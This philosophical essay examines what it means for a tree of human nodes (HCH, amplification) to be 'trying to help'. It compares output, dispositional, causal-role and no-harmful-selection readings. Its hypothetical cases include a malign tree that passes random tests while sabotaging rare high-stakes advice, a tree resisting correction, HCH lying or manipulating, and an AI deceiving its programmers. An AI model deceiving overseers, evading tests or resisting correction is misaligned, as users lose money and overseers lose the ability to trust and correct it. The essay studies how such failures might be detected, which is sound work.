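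The exchange still leaves a problem about intent. When we say that a person is trying to help, we usually mean that she uses her sense of what others want to decide what to do. If splitting up the task removes that sense, something else has to replace it. Researchers might teach the nodes to detect ambiguity through a long series of tiny steps, but Dai said this would turn them into "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that a computer could run just as well. Christiano gave two reasons for still using people. A hand-written algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, and amplification could then help produce a fast approximation. People who see only small inputs can also do more than hand-written rules. Both reasons concern what the tree can do, and neither depends on the nodes' good will.

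Christiano takes the idea further than Dai did. If enough copies of a person who answers only simple questions could together become arbitrarily smart, engineers could record those answers in a giant table and get the same results by looking them up repeatedly. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people.

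Suppose a careful person filled in such a table years ago and then died. A user now asks about her savings, and the system gives her excellent advice. No person is trying to help her when the system answers. If the system is trying to help, that must be because of how the table's entries fit together.

Two readers of Yudkowsky's post gave the nodes' motives a very small role. One thought that aligned nodes guarantee only that no node is trying to sabotage the system. He read Christiano as saying that the alignment of the whole comes from thinking carefully in advance about how the nodes should act, and that a lookup table could do the rest. The other argued that if each node faithfully does its job, its own alignment is irrelevant, and everything depends on the strategy for combining the nodes' work. Both claims are about where a tree's alignment comes from, and both are compatible with the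 tree having an aim. No one in this debate defends the deflationary view outright for HCH.

In some trees, the nodes are more than transistors. Another reader thought it plausible that large teams of scientists who each think for a week could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. He doubted that ten million scientists who each think for ten minutes could match one who thinks for a week, even though their combined time is about 190 years. A newcomer can absorb what others have found and add to it in a week, but not in ten minutes. Christiano replied that a tree could divide up the knowledge too, with different people responsible for different parts of a theory.

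Christiano hoped to settle the matter by experiment. A 2018 reply to Yudkowsky's post predicted that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could break such tasks into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. Two years later, its writer reported reasonable progress on easier physics problems, though it was much slower than he had hoped.

### Good nodes in a bad organisation

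Christiano accepts that good nodes don't guarantee a good tree. In 2018, he told Dai that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that a long computation can be unaligned even if the person who carries it out is aligned. He also conceded to Yudkowsky that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", which would leave the project with the problem it set out to solve. His case for safety depends on building trees that don't add any unaligned optimisation.

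Christiano describes two ways in which a group of corrigible people can fail to be corrigible. Ideas or habits that are good at spreading may come to dominate the group, and some may develop into something that pursues goals of its own. Or the members may set up a harmful search by accident. Christiano imagines a tree that asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of her values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but by the second the tree is treating the description as a fixed goal rather than a guess about the user. If the description is slightly wrong, the tree has a reason to stop her from correcting it. Christiano says that the people in the tree would need to be sensible and also know which kinds of optimisation cause this problem, which he considers an important unsolved question of theory.

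In his discussion with Dai, he suggested a better second question: given that this is my best guess about what the user values, what should I do? Suppose the description lists long-term growth as the user's goal. A tree that asks what is best for long-term growth will recommend shares, but one that treats growth as only its best guess has a reason to check first whether she needs a house deposit by spring. The apple-buyer differs in the same way from the machine that only ever fetches apples.

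The example is awkward for the deflationary view. The two trees could have the same nodes, all equally kind, and differ only in the wording of one message. A deflationist can say that the trees have different dispositions, since one tends to ask about the deposit and the other doesn't. But to explain why they behave differently, he has to mention the message and the goal it sets for the nodes.

### HCH as a person with a very large staff

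Some people think HCH has intentions in much the same way a person does. *Humans Consulting HCH*, the essay that introduces HCH, presents it as the best precise model available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. If HCH does reach the judgment a person would reach with unlimited help, it should want what she would want.

In an online discussion of HCH, one participant concluded that it is an agent and that people are wrong to think of it as a tool. He argued that a successfully aligned HCH would lie, manipulate people or refuse to answer exactly when its human would, given the same resources and time to think. In his example, the human knows that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it, and someone asks HCH for the capital of France. A system that merely tended to answer questions well would say "Paris", but HCH would say "42", because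 the human would.

He also distinguished values from goals. HCH might share the human's values but pursue very different goals because it has vastly more resources. We can know some things a person wouldn't do and still have little idea what she would do with a trillion dollars. Another participant hoped that HCH could be a meek research assistant that works on any question it receives. The first participant replied that the usual argument for trusting HCH is that it imitates a human, which gives us no reason to expect it to be meek where the human wouldn't be.

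HCH is an agent in this sense only if someone in the tree can connect what the tree knows with what the human cares about. This is easy in the example because the person at the root knows about "42". If only one person at the bottom knew about it, the tree would save the world only if the information travelled up through every layer in between. If that person is only asked how to spell "Paris", he may never find out that his information matters.

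An ordinary company has a partial solution. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that companies are only moderately unaligned because their executives have a fair idea of the whole picture, though they rely on middle managers for the details. The adviser in the savings tree has a similar overview. He knows a user exists, he reads the three reports, and he can refuse to pass on advice that would ruin her. The tree's advice can therefore reflect his intentions even if the person who looked up a fee has never heard of her. In a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, by contrast, the person at the root may pass on an answer he can't judge.

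Long chains of delegation also tend to distort aims. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that if well-meaning assistants keep delegating to others, the one a hundred layers down will probably have an extremely distorted idea of what the user cares about. It proposes that every assistant check with its overseer when unsure. If these questions reliably reach the overseers and corrections reliably reach the assistants, there is a much stronger case that the tree shares the intentions of the person at its root.

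In practice, the "human" whom engineers imitate at the root of the tree would probably be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers, rather than a single person. Saying that HCH has the intentions of its human would then leave open whether that group has intentions.

### Goals that no member holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have intentions. On their account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. Their first example is a small robot that moves around a table and stands fallen cylinders upright. The robot qualifies as a simple agent, though no single part of it needs to represent cylinders.

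The argument about groups starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three advisers agree to recommend a fund only if the user can leave her money invested for five years and its fees are low.

| | Can she wait five years? | Are the fees low? | Recommend the fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Third adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

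Each adviser is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. One remedy is to vote only on the conditions and base the recommendation on the results. The group then recommends the fund even though two of its three members oppose it. If there were a third condition, and each adviser rejected a different one, the group would recommend the fund even though every member opposed it.

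List and Pettit conclude that a rational group may need views and goals that most of its members don't share, though these still depend on the members and on how the group combines their judgements. If they are right, the deflationary argument is incomplete. It shows that no node's good will is the plan's aim, but the tree might still have an aim of its own.

To apply their account to a tree, we would have to find something in the tree that specifies what it should bring about. This could be an instruction, included with every question, that tells each node to find out what the user wants and serve that. The tree would also need a representation of her wishes and circumstances, and a way to change its answer when the answer doesn't fit them. Christiano told Dai that a tree could represent someone's values as a large collection of messages, including what she mostly cares about in a certain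 kind of situation and what might change her mind. No node would need to read them all. Even a lookup table might qualify if its entries worked together in this way.

The groups that List and Pettit discuss, such as courts and companies, last for years, keep records, and can notice when a decision conflicts with an earlier one. The savings tree dissolves after answering one question, but it could still pursue a goal until then if the adviser can compare a draft with what the user needs and send it back when it falls short. If the nodes only pass answers upwards and never revise them, it is much harder to see what in the tree would count as pursuing a goal.

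A helpful tree therefore has at least a disposition to help, and some trees may have nothing more. A bureaucracy that happens to give good advice because its sums come out well may be one of them. But neither Yudkowsky's example nor Dai's shows that every tree is like this, and there is a good case that a tree is trying to help the user if it keeps track of what she wants and revises its answers to suit. The deflationist can reply that this is also a disposition, since saying that an instruction guides a tree partly means that the tree's answers would change in certain ways if the instruction were different. That seems right, but this disposition requires far more of a tree than a tendency to give helpful answers, and two trees that have given the same advice so far may differ in whether they have it.

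## Which functional definitions of "trying to help" are available?

A functional definition of "trying to help" refers to what a system does or how its parts affect one another, and leaves aside what it might feel like to want something. At least four such definitions are available for a tree. The table orders them by how much an investigator would need to know about the tree to apply them.

| Reading | The tree is trying to help if | What an investigator examines |
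|---|---|---|
| Output | its answers are usually helpful | a sample of answers |
| Wide dispositional | its answers stay helpful after disturbances, and it accepts correction | answers given after deliberate interference |
| Causal-role | some state of the tree represents what the user wants and guides the answer | the messages, and what depends on them |
| No-harmful-selection | no process in the tree selects answers for their harmful effects | every process that chooses between answers |

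### The output reading

The output reading requires a set of questions, how often each one comes up, and a judge who decides which answers are helpful. Under this reading, the tree is trying to help if a question drawn at those frequencies gets a helpful answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the maximum allowed failure rate.

At an error rate of 1% per person, the savings tree gave bad advice 12.2% of the time, so it counts as trying to help if ε is 0.15 but not if ε is 0.1. That is odd if trying is all-or-nothing, but normal if trying is a disposition. Glass can be more or less fragile, and people call it fragile without agreeing on how hard a knock it should survive.

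Suppose the set contains 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.01. Because the definition averages over questions, a tree could give terrible advice on ten of them every time and still qualify, even if those were the only ten about retirement. A stricter version would require a 99% success rate on each question separately. Neither version covers questions outside the set, which is a drawback because Christiano designed amplification for questions that nobody can yet answer well.

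The choice of judge matters just as much. Suppose the user invests £10,000 in a fund that grows by 5% a year before fees. After twenty years she has about £25,500 if the annual fee is 0.2%, and about £18,100 if it is 2%. She might be equally pleased with either recommendation when she receives it. Twenty years later she would call one of them bad advice, if she learned what the other fund would have returned. An expert could tell her immediately, but he would rely on his own idea of what she wants, and some questions have no experts. Christiano's criterion refers to what the operator wants, which suggests that she should be the judge, presumably with better information than she has when she receives the advice. Using her better-informed judgment makes the definition more faithful to what she wants but much harder to apply.

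The model for this reading comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle compared statements about a person's dispositions to tickets that permit certain inferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gilbert Ryle*). If we know that John knows French, we may infer that he understands what he reads in *Le Monde* and can manage a telephone call in French. We don't withdraw the statement because he failed to follow a remark while drunk or couldn't translate a highly technical treatise. Ryle thought the vagueness of "knows French" didn't make it any less useful.

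Ryle also denied that such a statement has to report something hidden. People often know that a wire conducts electricity without having discovered any concealed process in it. A theorist who insists that the inference needs hidden "rails" to run on has inferred the rails too, so by his own standard that inference needs further rails. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argues in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that a person can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how the bank's machinery tracks them. Likewise, a user who has had good advice for years may reasonably expect more of it without knowing whether it comes from thirteen people or one machine.

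The output reading is much narrower than Ryle's own view. He thought an open-ended list of things would support "Jones believes the earth is round", including what Jones says, does, infers and imagines. He also didn't think statements about minds could be translated into statements about behaviour. The output reading keeps his idea of an inference ticket but restricts it to a single inference, from a question in the set to a helpful answer. People who say an adviser is trying to help usually expect more than that, for example that he will check a figure that looks wrong.

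### The wide dispositional reading

The wide dispositional reading also covers what the tree does when something goes wrong. It draws on the philosophers of science R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who wanted to explain goal-directed behaviour without assuming that anything with a goal must have a mind. The standard examples included the thermostat and the homing missile, which changes course when its target moves.

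Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, describes the two marks of goal-directed behaviour that this tradition settled on. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it changes its behaviour to compensate for anything that would otherwise stop it reaching the goal. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates both with a hungry rat in a maze, which finds the food at the centre from any entrance and finds another way round if someone blocks a passage. Kodaj defines having a goal as having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it.

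Nagel's version is more exact. Suppose a system has several parts, each of which can be in various states, and the system is in its goal state. A change in one part is a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed towards the goal if, when a primary variation happens, the other parts change so that the system stays in the goal state or returns to it. Nagel allowed changes in the environment to count in the same way.

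In the savings tree, the parts are the thirteen nodes and the goal state is that the draft advice suits the user. A helper's report that gives a fund's fee as a tenth of its true value is a primary variation, because the advice would not suit the user if the other nodes carried on as before. The tree compensates if the adviser notices that comparable funds charge far more and asks another helper to check. If messages only travel upwards and no node may ask again, the false fee goes into the advice.

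This gives a definition in the same form as the output reading. The tree is trying to help only if, for every disturbance on a chosen list, its answer is still helpful with probability at least 1 − ε. If someone reports a false fee in 1% of cases, and the tree gives bad advice in exactly those cases, its answers are helpful 99% of the time overall but never after that disturbance. Nagel, Braithwaite and others accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so a tree that stays helpful under more kinds of disturbance is more strongly directed towards helping.

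The list has to contain real variety. Andrew Woodfield, a critic of this tradition, objected that almost any behaviour looks plastic if its starting points are described finely enough. A rat that finds the food from only one entrance will also find it if a single molecule at that entrance is different. Kodaj answers that the starting points and the goal have to be described at the same level of detail. Similarly, someone could ask a tree how to invest £10,000, then £10,001, then £10,002, and claim that it had passed thousands of tests, even though the questions barely differ.

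Another critic, Israel Scheffler, pointed out that a system which reliably reaches its goal also reliably produces whatever comes with it. If the rat always defecates after eating, defecating would seem to count as a goal too. Kodaj's answer is to arrange a situation in which one happens without the other, and see which the rat still achieves. To test a tree whose advice both suits the user and pleases her, an investigator would likewise have to find cases where the best advice is unwelcome, such as when she can't afford to retire.

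The best-known objection is that the two marks fit too many things. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push, yet most people wouldn't say it has a goal. Kodaj replies that the marble isn't really persistent, because barriers on the inside of the bowl would stop it. Tugby asks why we shouldn't call the marble goal-directed to a very low degree. Nagel instead added a requirement that the variables controlling the system be independent of one another, as they are in a steam engine with a governor. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms.

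Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no such addition works. A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two independent forces that restore it to rest, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude a clear case of goal-directedness, the regulation of water in mammals' blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and together they keep it at about 90% water. Each responds only to the concentration of water, not to the other. Many trees are organised like this, with helpers who each respond to the user's question and never communicate, so this requirement would wrongly exclude them too.

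Bedau also rejects calling every such system goal-directed, partly because a faulty system would then count as having the wrong goal. For example, if a broken sensor made a thermostat keep a room at 30 degrees, however often someone opened the window, the thermostat would count as aiming at 30 degrees.

Accepting correction isn't one of Nagel's or Braithwaite's marks, and persistence can work against it. Suppose the goal is long-term growth and the user wants to withdraw her money for a house deposit. Her decision is then an obstacle to the goal, and a tree that talked her out of it would count as persistent. The wide dispositional reading therefore has to state the goal as advice that suits whatever the user turns out to want. It also needs a separate clause, drawn from Christiano's idea of corrigibility, that if she tells the tree it has misunderstood her, its later answers follow what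 she said.

### The causal-role reading

The causal-role reading concerns what happens inside the tree when it produces an answer. Its name comes from functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is whatever state has the right causes and effects. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defines a mental state as the occupant of a causal role, connected in specified ways to what a creature senses, how it moves and its other mental states.

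Lewis introduces the idea with a detective who describes what the unknown culprits did and how they dealt with one another. The suspects then learn which of them fits each part. In everyday psychology, we similarly describe what an intention does before we know what in the brain does it.

Applied to a tree, the reading requires a state with three features:

- It depends on evidence about what the user wants, such as her question and her replies.
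- It combines with the tree's information about the world to determine the answer.
- If its content had been different, the answer would have differed to match.

Functionalism improves on an account based only on dispositions mainly by defining a mental state partly through its connections to other states. An adviser who intends to help will recommend a fund if he thinks its fee is 0.2% and advise against it if he thinks the fee is 2%. His intention is the same in both cases, so no single behaviour goes with it. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists of being too liberal, because they ascribe mental properties to things that don't have them. The two views are still fairly close. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls himself an "ex-Rylean" who has kept part of Ryle's legacy, and says he doesn't know whether he is a functionalist, because people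 dispute what the word means.

In *The nature of mental states*, Hilary Putnam proposes that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". He models the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose current state and input fix the probabilities of what it does next. Lewis's definition would identify the intention to help with whichever messages happen to play the part, but under Putnam's it would be a state of the tree's organisation as a whole. Another tree could then be in the same state with quite different messages.

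Lewis and Putnam also have different aims. Lewis draws his causal roles from what everyone already believes about minds, while Putnam offers an empirical hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes functional definitions that analyse the meanings of ordinary words from those that may draw on scientific findings. Christiano's attitude is closer to the scientific kind, since he expected research to sharpen the concept of "trying".

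If the adviser in the savings tree keeps the user's needs in mind while he reads the three reports, the required state is easy to find because it is mostly in his head. In a larger tree whose nodes see only fragments, the goal might be spread over many messages. One might record that the user needs money in the spring, another that she has lost money before and hated it, and another that her job is insecure.

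Lewis's definition doesn't require the occupant of a role to be in one place. A goal spread across several messages can therefore qualify, but only if something in the tree reconciles them. Suppose the user changes her mind about the house. If the relevant messages change, and the parts of the tree that used them revise their work, then the messages together play the role of an intention. But suppose one message records that she wants safety and another that she wants growth, and the adviser follows whichever he read last. Each message can affect the advice, but no state in the tree represents what she wants overall.

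Putnam's account makes it hard to call this the tree's intention. He stipulated that no organism capable of feeling pain has parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single thing in pain. If the same rule applied to intentions, no tree made of people could have any, and neither could the courts and companies that List and Pettit regard as agents. But the reasons for the rule are weaker for intentions than for pain. It is fairly ordinary to say that a company intends to open a branch in Leeds, though it may be strange to suppose that it suffers in addition to its staff.

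Block raises a related doubt about functionalism. He imagines the people of China, linked by radio, each following simple rules so that together they have the same functional organisation as one person's mind for an hour. He doubts that this system would have any mental states, especially feelings. HCH is uncomfortably similar to it. However, the safety argument only needs the tree to have a state that keeps its answers directed at what the user wants, and Block's doubts about such a state are weaker than his doubts about feelings.

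### The no-harmful-selection reading

On the last reading, a tree is trying to help if no process in it selects answers for their harmful effects. This negative condition comes from Christiano's older use of "benign" and from his worries about accidental searches and self-spreading ideas in a group of well-meaning people.

A process selects an answer for an effect if it had alternatives and would have chosen one of them if this answer did not have the effect. The helper who earns a commission selected the false fee because it helped sell the fund, and would have reported the true fee otherwise. The helper with the out-of-date table did not select a number for its effect, and would have reported the same number regardless of the result.

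A better condition is that no process in the tree both selects answers for an effect that harms the user and would keep doing so if it had accurate information about her and the effect. Without the test of accurate information, every sincere piece of bad advice would count as harmful selection. An honest adviser who believes the false fee also chooses his words so that the user will buy the fund, and buying it will harm her, but he would stop once he learned the true fee. The helper on commission would continue. If harmful selection had to mean selecting for harm as such, his would not count, since he wouldn't mind if the fund made her rich.

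Thirteen honest people meet this condition, but so would thirteen bored people who answered accurately because someone paid them by the hour. This reading is therefore the furthest of the four from the ordinary meaning of "trying", though it may be enough for the induction.

The condition is also hard to check, because a harmful process may involve several nodes and not be carried out by any one of them alone. The savings tree has 8,191 groups of one or more nodes that could in principle carry out such a process, and a tree of 40 nodes has about 1.1 trillion. To avoid examining each group separately, investigators would need a reason to rule out most of them.

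### How Christiano ascribes beliefs to a computation

The causal-role and no-harmful-selection readings both require an investigator to work out what some part of a tree represents or selects for. Christiano faced the same difficulty with beliefs when he asked whether a tree could be better informed than any simpler computation, including one trying to trick it. For example, if a program proposes a computer design with a hidden weakness that will let an attacker in, the tree ought to know about the weakness too. To state this condition, he needed a way to say what an arbitrary computation believes.

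Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, suggests several procedures:

- **By its answers.** Give the computation questions in some encoding and treat its replies as its beliefs, or work out what beliefs would explain the replies.
- **By rationalising its behaviour.** Assume that it is trying to achieve something, and ask what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. If a program that plays chess is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes Black will win a certain line of play.
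- **By what its behaviour depends on.** Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. Then the program "knows" that 113,327 is prime.

Christiano acknowledges that asking a system what it believes goes wrong if the system speaks another language or isn't honest. The prime number example depends on what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false, and he isn't sure anyone can make this precise.

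Different procedures can also ascribe different beliefs to the same system. An investigator could treat the chess program as trying to win and infer beliefs about chess, or treat it as trying to look human and infer beliefs about how people play. A system that gives different answers in English and Spanish could have two sets of beliefs, and so could two parts of one system. Christiano doesn't try to choose between them. He expects procedures to differ even about a person's beliefs, and doesn't claim a unique answer to what that person "really" believes.

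Instead, he requires the tree to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable ascription. He defines "better informed" from the standpoint of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the tree's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the other computation. The tree's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

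𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In words, the observer's best guess about X matches the estimate she expects the tree to have, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs. For example, if X is a fund's annual fee, and she learns that the tree estimates it at about 2% and the other computation at about 0.2%, she expects the fee to be about 2%.

This makes the result depend on the observer. Christiano gives the example of Google engineers who believe that their AI serves its user's interests reasonably well. The user might disagree if her beliefs differ from theirs. The output reading had the same problem, since someone had to decide which answers were helpful. A more elaborate definition doesn't remove it.

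The definition then depends on which ascriptions are reasonable, which Christiano calls its biggest source of informality. His rule of thumb is that the ascription shouldn't do the "hard work". Suppose a machine answers "yes" to every question. Someone could ask it whether a difficult theorem is true and credit it with knowing the answer, but the knowledge would belong to whoever chose the question.

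Putnam later gave an extreme example in which a system's function comes entirely from the ascription. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton with a finite number of states, which Chalmers discusses in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. The argument relies on a rock never being in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose a financial advice program goes through the steps "ask about timing", "check the fee" and "recommend a fund". If we label the rock's states at three successive moments with these steps, in order, the rock appears to have run the program and given financial advice.

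Chalmers replies that a system implements a program only if its parts correspond to the program's parts and it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. The rock fails the second condition because it would have gone through the same states even if the user had needed her money in the spring.

### Can aims be ascribed in the same way?

An investigator could start by asking a tree what it is aiming at. The tree will probably answer that it wants to help, which is some evidence if the node that answers knows how the rest of the tree works. But the node may just be repeating an instruction, and a dishonest tree would give the same answer.

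To work out what the tree wants by rationalising its behaviour, one would have to assume what it believes. Christiano avoids this problem when he works out what the chess program believes, because he assumes that it wants to win. If the savings tree recommends a fund with ruinous fees, it may want to help the user and believe that the fees are low, or it may want to enrich the fund's manager and know that they are high. Both explanations fit the advice. One reader of Christiano's essay objected that, for agents who aren't perfectly rational, nobody can in general deduce preferences from outputs, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. He thought that ascribing beliefs had the same flaw, so the investigator would in effect be prescribing them.

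It is more promising to look at what the tree's behaviour depends on. A loyal tree recommends whatever suits the user, while a bought tree recommends whatever pays a commission. A growth fund suits the user if she can wait ten years, and a cash fund suits her if she needs the money by spring.

| When she needs the money | Which fund pays commission | Loyal tree recommends | Bought tree recommends |
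|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | Growth | Growth | Growth |
| In ten years | Cash | Growth | Cash |
| By spring | Growth | Cash | Growth |
| By spring | Cash | Cash | Cash |

The two trees give the same advice in half of these situations. But if an investigator varies the commission and the needs of the person being advised separately, one tree's advice will change with her needs and the other's with the commission. This test doesn't require supposing that a mathematical truth is false, so it is better founded than the prime-number example.

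It also helps to separate aims from knowledge. If the loyal tree relies on an out-of-date table, its advice depends on her needs and on the figure in the table, but not on the true fee, as one would expect from a tree that is trying to help but is badly informed. The investigator must check that the tree has been told about her needs. The assistant who buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges would look indifferent to her tastes if nobody had told him what they were.

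The same test limits how much the ascription can explain. The investigator should choose her labels before she sees the answers, and she should be able to use them to predict correctly what the tree will do in cases she hasn't tried. If she applied the label "trying to help" to a rock, she couldn't use it to predict what would change if the user's circumstances changed.

Distillation creates a further difficulty, because any harmful selection could have happened entirely in the process that trained the distilled model. *Nuances with ascription universality* describes a somewhat similar case, in which an AI system deceives its programmers and a lookup table reproduces everything the system would have said. The table is just as dangerous, but an investigator who searches it for hidden reasoning will find none. Christiano's reply was to apply the standard to the training process, where the malicious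 reasoning took place. For the same reason, the no-harmful-selection reading has to cover the process that produced the tree's members as well as the messages between them.

Christiano can be generous about which beliefs to ascribe to a program, but the same generosity doesn't work for aims. He finds that the crazier beliefs are easier for the tree to compete with, and he told one reader that it does no harm even to say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God. With aims, the difficulty is that almost any good conduct is compatible with some harmful aim. A patient swindler, for example, would also give honest advice until the user trusted him with a larger sum. No tree would pass a test that required it to be innocent under every aim someone could ascribe to it, while the rock might pass if one favourable ascription were enough. An investigator who ascribes aims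 therefore has to say which ascriptions are reasonable, and Christiano's account gives her only examples and a rule of thumb.

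## Does judging by outputs erase the difference between a mistake and a malign failure?

The output reading judges a tree only by its answers, so an investigator who uses it avoids these disputes about which aims to ascribe to the tree. But it can rank a malign tree above an honest one, as an invented example shows.

Two trees answer the same million questions about money. In 100 high-stakes questions, a user asks whether to put her savings of £250,000 into a fund, and mentions that she will need the money back within five years. The fund has low fees and a good record, but it keeps 40% of anything savers withdraw in the first ten years. The right answer is no, because a user who invests would lose £100,000. The other 999,900 questions concern small matters, such as which of two accounts pays more interest.

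Tree A makes random mistakes, giving a bad answer to one question in a thousand. Tree B answers every ordinary question correctly and every high-stakes question wrongly. One of its helpers receives a share of the fund's early-withdrawal penalties, so he steers people into the fund if they will have to withdraw early.

Over the million questions, A gives about 1,000 bad answers and B gives 100, so their error rates are 0.1% and 0.01%. If the output reading allows a failure rate of 0.05%, B is trying to help and A isn't.

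Random testing also makes B look better. If an investigator draws 3,000 questions at random, A answers all of them well with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and B does so with probability 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. If she knows that she has one of these two trees and thinks each equally likely, a perfect score should make her about 94% confident that she has the malign one. She would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of B's failures. Since independent mistakes accumulate as a tree grows, large honest trees may well look more like A than like a tree that never errs.

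### Counting the damage

An obvious reply is that the investigator should weigh each failure by the harm it does instead of comparing error rates. A gives an average of 0.1 bad answers to the high-stakes questions, and B gives 100. If a bad answer costs £10 on an ordinary question and £100,000 on a high-stakes one, A's mistakes cost users about £20,000 on average, while B's cost £10 million. Even with other figures, B does more damage as long as a high-stakes failure is more than about ten times as bad as an ordinary one.

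In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes when an unweighted average would be good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Engineers can then let a system make mistakes, retrain it on the results, and accept the losses in the meantime. Formally, he wants the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before engineers can retrain the system on what happened, and T is the number of decisions.

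With a million decisions and a delay of one decision, this comes to 1,000ρ, ignoring a constant. If no decision can cost more than £10, the target allows a total loss of £10,000, or a penny per question. If a single decision can cost £100,000, it allows £100 million. Tree B would easily meet that target, since it costs its users a tenth as much. Christiano intends the target only for cases where ρk is small compared with everything at stake, and he treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the problem.

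He also warns that a situation can be dangerous even if every decision is low-stakes, because it may deteriorate in many small steps that people don't understand. A tree that put a million users into slightly inferior funds, costing each £20, would do twice as much damage as B without a single severe failure. A judge can weigh failures by severity only if it can recognise the harm.

The investigator also has to find the high-stakes questions, and a random sample of 3,000 contains only 0.3 of them on average. If she knows which ones to ask, she can easily tell these trees apart by asking all 100, because A usually answers every one correctly and B gets every one wrong. But if she has never heard of the penalty, she will mark B's answers as correct.

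### A third tree with the same answers

Weighing failures by severity separates A from B because they fail on different questions. It doesn't detect what either tree is aiming at, so it can't distinguish B from tree C, where everyone is honest and competent but nobody knows about the withdrawal penalty. C recommends the fund to the same 100 users as B, and its answers to all million questions match B's word for word.

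Any score that depends only on these answers must be the same for B and C, however it weights accuracy, financial loss or customer satisfaction. The output reading therefore preserves differences in how often trees fail and how much harm they do, but erases the difference between a benign mistake and a malign failure whenever both produce the same answers.

The 100 users lose the same amount either way, so the difference may not matter to them, but it should matter to engineers because better information would fix C and not B.

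Different combinations of desire and belief can produce the same behaviour. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attributes this old objection to behavioural definitions of desire to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Tree C wants to help but doesn't know about the penalty, while the helper in B wants penalties and knows all about them.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy, π = p(R), that specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, ignorance and bias. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the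 reward function and always produce the same policy.

At least three explanations therefore fit any tree whatsoever:

- It wants nothing, and would give the same answers whatever it wanted.
- It wants to give exactly the answers it gives, and succeeds every time.
- It wants to avoid giving those answers, and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

On the last of these, a tree with a flawless record could be trying to harm its users and failing every time. More observation can't rule this out, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the silly explanations are among the simplest, and every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about equal complexity in which the agent wants the opposite and plans in reverse. This part of their argument is less rigorous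 than the theorem, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, which is an open problem.

They conclude that inferring wants from behaviour requires "normative" assumptions, which observation alone can't provide. For trees, one plausible assumption is that a tree which has a relevant fact will use it to pursue its aim. If so, an investigator can try to tell B from C by making sure both have the fact.

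### Supplying the missing fact

The wide dispositional reading includes how a tree responds to correction, so it can separate B from C even though their answers have matched so far. The investigator tells each tree that the fund keeps 40% of early withdrawals, then asks the 100 questions again. C changes its advice every time. B's dishonest helper already knew about the penalty, so the message gives him no new reason to change his advice. He may ignore it or argue that it doesn't apply. He may also stop recommending this fund and steer people towards another with a similar penalty, so the investigator has to count failures on new questions as well as the original 100.

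| | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bad answers in a million | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Average bad answers to high-stakes questions | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a perfect score on 3,000 random questions | 5% | 74% | 74% |
| High-stakes failures after correction | 0.1 | About 100, perhaps with another fund | 0 |

An honest tree can fail this test. In C, the message might reach the helper who looks up past returns and never get to the adviser. C might also reasonably doubt the message, since a rival fund could easily sabotage a tree that believes every warning. The investigator should therefore give the fact to the nodes that write the advice and let them verify it. If the tree still recommends the fund, incompetence becomes less plausible, though still possible.

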